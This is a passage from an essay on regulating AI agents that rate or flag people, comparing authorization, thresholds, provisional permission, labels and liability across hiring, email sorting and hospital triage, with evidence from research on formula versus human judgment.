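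A broader version of the objection is that a number has no effect until someone acts on it. Zhao and Wei give this some support by describing validation as an argument that connects a job, a measure, an outcome and a decision, which is incomplete without the decision. A company could therefore add no restrictions on its agents and instead forbid recruiters to sort by unapproved columns. That would prevent much of the same harm, but it would depend on every recruiter knowing the rule and recognizing an unapproved column, even when sorting by it would save seventeen hours.

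The objection about wording is harder to answer, and it seems to rule out requiring authorization for every evaluation. An agent that drafts a school report might call a child "thoughtful", and one that handles complaints might call a customer's problem "serious". If every such judgment needed approval, agents could hardly write about people at all. A rule limited to outputs that place many people on a common scale for a decision seems to avoid this problem. It would cover the fit column but not "thoughtful", though it would also miss a single harmful label, such as "drug allergy" in one patient's summary.

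Cost is a more serious problem for small employers than for large vendors. The law firm ZwillGen expects significant compliance work for vendors if courts treat them as credit-reporting agencies. A scoring permission could cost more because it would also require evidence about job performance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20 between a rating and performance, an employer needs data on about 190 hires. A warehouse that hires 20 packers a year would need nearly ten years to hire that many. A vendor with 100 such customers could reach that number in about five weeks, plus the time needed to observe the hires' performance.

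Small employers might not need their own study, though. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues say in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* that an organization with little data can take the weight of each factor from published research, or average the opinions of several experts. Allowing these methods would make authorization much cheaper. Requiring a local study for every job would probably push small employers toward a few large vendors, or back to reading résumés without help.

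### How well people judge without a score

Recruiters also form opinions of applicants, without having to validate those opinions first. If a rule stops an agent from rating applicants, the recruiter usually relies on their own judgment instead. Psychologists have compared such judgment with formulas for more than seventy years, and human judgment has mostly done worse.

Formulas have a consistent but often small advantage over professionals in making predictions. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons and found that formulas did at least as well as professionals in nearly all of them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, by Grove and Meehl, later reported the same pattern in 136 studies. A meta-analysis of those studies by Grove,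 Zald and colleagues (2000) put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. Formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and professionals in 6% to 16%. The two were about equally accurate in the rest.

Kuncel and colleagues looked only at hiring and admissions. They collected 25 samples from 17 studies in which both people and formulas made predictions about candidates, and the people had at least as much information as the formulas. The table gives the average correlation between each kind of prediction and the later outcomes.

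| Outcome | Formula | Overall human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Career advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

For job performance, a correlation of 0.44 means that if an employer picked two workers at random, the one the formula rated higher would be the better worker about 65% of the time, assuming normal distributions. With a correlation of 0.28, it would be 59%. However, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes under the most cautious statistical adjustment. In one study of 38 students, professors' ratings did much better than the formula (0.74 against 0.54).

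The people in these studies often knew the job and the organization well, but their inconsistency seems to have made their predictions less accurate than the formulas'. Someone might give past achievements a lot of weight for one candidate and very little for the next, and such changes rarely improve the prediction. Even a formula that imitates an expert's past judgments tends to predict better than the expert, because it applies the expert's usual weights every time.

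Hiring methods also differ a lot. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that most of them remain useful but predict job performance less well than psychologists had believed. Earlier researchers had adjusted correlations upward to allow for the narrow range of scores among people who had already been hired. The adjustment was often too large, because about 80% of the studies tested current employees whose employer had not used that test to select them. Some psychologists dispute the new estimates.

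*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists revised correlations between hiring methods and job performance. Structured interviews, which ask every applicant the same job-related questions and score the answers by a set rule, rank first at 0.42, followed by job knowledge tests at 0.40 and work samples at 0.33. Unstructured interviews are at 0.19 and years of experience at 0.07. These are averages. In about one workplace in ten, a structured interview would be expected to fall below 0.18, which is no better than an ordinary unstructured one. The list doesn't include AI ratings because too few studies of them existed.

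Bail decisions are a larger example. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* summarizes a study by Kleinberg and colleagues of judges in New York City. The researchers trained a model to predict which defendants would miss court and simulated releasing people according to its predictions. Missed court dates could have fallen by up to about 25% with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail could have fallen by up to about 42% with no more missed court dates.

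The researchers could not observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, so they estimated it, partly by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. They also treated the decision as a choice between release and detention, leaving out whether to set bail and how much. In the randomized trial in Dane County, by contrast, automatically following its simpler formula would have produced more errors than the judge made, so whether a formula outperforms judges can vary by court.

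### When refusing a score makes decisions worse

This research offers limited support for leaving the agent free to rate people, because the winning predictions came from formulas, which Kuncel and colleagues define as rules that apply in the same way to every case. An agent that reads an application and comes up with a 72 is arguably closer to holistic judgment, which combines the facts by insight or intuition, since it might give more weight to degrees for one applicant and to experience for another. The bail model had also learned from the recorded outcomes of a very large number of defendants, while the fit rating was not fitted to the outcomes of any hires.

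The research applies better to an agent that only collects facts, leaving a fixed rule to combine them. Kuncel and colleagues say that people are good at gathering information and worse at combining it, and the same division of work might suit an agent. *Better Together* (2025) describes field experiments in which an AI system interviewed applicants for junior technical jobs. An expert who scored 60 of the interviews agreed with the system on 96.1% of the skill classifications. In one experiment, about 21% of the applicants who completed an interview had listed a required skill that the system then rated "Not Familiar". This is good evidence for using an agent to check specific skills, although the researchers had no data on later job performance.

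Whether a refusal makes hiring worse depends on what replaces the rating. If performance rises in a straight line with the rating, then

average performance of those chosen = r × average rating of those chosen

The average rating and average performance of the people chosen are both in standard deviations above the mean for all applicants, and r is the correlation between rating and performance. If ratings are normally distributed, the top fifth of applicants have an average rating of about 1.4. With r = 0.30, their performance would average 0.42 standard deviations above the mean. People chosen by an unstructured interview, with r = 0.19, would average 0.27, so refusing the rating would lose about a third of the benefit. If the rating had an r of only 0.10, the benefit would be 0.14, and returning to the interview would nearly double it.

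Nobody knows the r of the fit rating. But the recruiter can't interview 1,000 people, so the realistic alternative is skimming, or sorting by years of experience, which might have an r of about 0.10. An unvalidated rating doesn't have to be very good to beat that. This is a strong argument against a company that requires permission for ratings but has approved none, because it has effectively chosen skimming, which it hasn't tested either.

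The company could avoid the problem by having an alternative ready, such as a checklist for the packing job that the agent could fill in. Experts could agree on points for a forklift certificate, shift work and previous packing experience. Mukundan and colleagues also want human procedures to face equivalent scrutiny. The company could ask its recruiters to skim the same 200 expert-rated applications it uses to test the agent. If the agent's scores matched the experts' much more closely than the recruiters' did, it would be hard to defend refusing the agent permission until the evidence was perfect.

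### Middle positions for hiring

A company or a legislature could require permission only above a threshold. The fit rating, which affects 1,000 applicants' chances of a job, would exceed almost any threshold based on stakes or scale. A threshold based on scale would exempt an employer with five applicants, which partly answers the cost objection. But 200 such employers using the same model would together rate 1,000 people with the same errors, and only the model's provider could count the total. Mukundan and colleagues suggest considering whether anyone would notice a mistake and could reverse it. Mistakes in hiring are hard to notice and reverse, since the employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have worked.

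A threshold based on reuse would let the recruiter look at a rating during the current task but require permission before anyone saved it or sent it on. This would have stopped the manager from finding an old "fit" score eleven months later. It would not have prevented the original harm, because sorting the column once was enough to cause it.

Provisional permission would let an agent start rating people before all the evidence was available. Mukundan and colleagues say that a regulator could authorize a controlled evaluation separately, without allowing adverse decisions based on the disputed claim. The first stage could be a predictive study, with the ratings hidden from recruiters. If the results were good, the second stage could use the ratings to add people to the shortlist but not to remove anyone.

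The employer would also have to interview some people with low ratings to learn about misses. In the running example, 30 of the 795 applicants below the cut-off are suitable, so 100 extra interviews would find about four of them. These interviews are expensive, and a busy company would be tempted to skip them and renew the permission anyway. Mukundan and colleagues recommend setting the standard of evidence before testing begins. A provisional permission could also end automatically on a fixed date, so the employer would have to produce results to keep it.

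A label would be much less burdensome than a separate authorization. The agent could put "nobody has checked whether this rating predicts job performance" above the column without blocking anything. But participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment followed advice that some of them considered poor, so a warning might have little effect on someone in a hurry. It could also be lost when somebody copied the numbers. The label might matter more after the rating was used, because an employer could hardly claim to have thought a labeled rating was validated.

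Making users liable avoids having to define a score in advance. A court would look at what happened to the applicant, regardless of whether the recruiter relied on a number, an adjective or the order of the summaries. Liability is harder to enforce when someone loses $100 and nobody knows about it. Group lawsuits can combine many small losses, and disclosure rules can help people discover them. The National Law Review points out that the credit-reporting claims against Eightfold don't require the plaintiffs to prove that its algorithm was biased. Liability would still give an employer little reason to test a rating that was useless but treated every group alike.

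### Sorting email

At the other extreme, someone might let an agent sort their own inbox into "urgent" and "can wait". The user sees the messages, soon notices mistakes and bears most of the consequences. Requiring validation would be absurd, since the user would spend more time rating test messages than the agent could save. A provisional permission would add paperwork for the same small problem, and a warning label would only repeat what the user already knows. A threshold based on stakes would rightly exempt this use.

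The exemption can't cover every inbox. Suppose the user manages apartments and the agent files a tenant's report of a gas smell under "can wait". The tenant never agreed to have the message sorted and could be badly hurt. A threshold based only on whether the agent rates people would miss this case, because the agent rated a message. Liability would work reasonably well here, since the tenant knows when they reported the smell and who ignored it, but the user would do better to send every message that mentions gas straight to a person.

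### Flagging patients for urgent care

Suppose a nurse asks an agent to summarize 40 patients' records, and the agent also marks 8 of the patients as urgent. Two patients really are urgent, and the agent has marked one of them. A doctor spends six minutes with each patient. If the doctor sees people in a random order, an urgent patient waits 117 minutes on average. If the doctor starts with the marked patients, the urgent patient the agent marked waits 21 minutes on average, but the one it missed waits 141.

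The flags reduce the average wait for urgent patients from 117 minutes to 81, so forbidding them would do harm if patients would otherwise be seen in random order. But suppose a trained nurse who also marked 8 patients would have caught both urgent ones. Each would then wait about 21 minutes, and relying on the agent instead would make one of them wait two hours longer. Whether to allow the flags depends mostly on whether the hospital would otherwise use a random order or a nurse like this.

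The stakes clearly justify requiring permission, and there is some reason to doubt a flag that an agent improvises. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study of 100 emergency visits in which 47% of GPT-4's summaries left out clinically relevant information and 42% contained hallucinations, although the average potential for harm was low. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may do much better. But an agent that misses similar details in a record could still fail to flag the patient who needs help most.

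Provisional permission suits this case better than it suits hiring. Staff eventually examine all 40 patients, including the unmarked ones, so the hospital can find out within hours or days whether the agent missed someone. It could run the agent alongside the nurses for a few weeks, without acting on its flags, and compare the results. If the agent found urgent patients whom the nurses had missed, the hospital could let its flags move patients forward while the nurses kept assessing everyone. But each false alarm makes somebody else wait six more minutes, so the hospital would still need to limit how many patients the agent could mark.

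A label saying that the flags were unvalidated might also be more useful to a nurse than to a recruiter, because the nurse can walk over and check the patient. But the patients at greatest risk are the ones without flags, so they would have no label either. Liability gives the hospital a reason to be careful, and a patient's family is more likely to discover a two-hour delay than an applicant is to discover a rating. However, liability doesn't help the patient during the delay.
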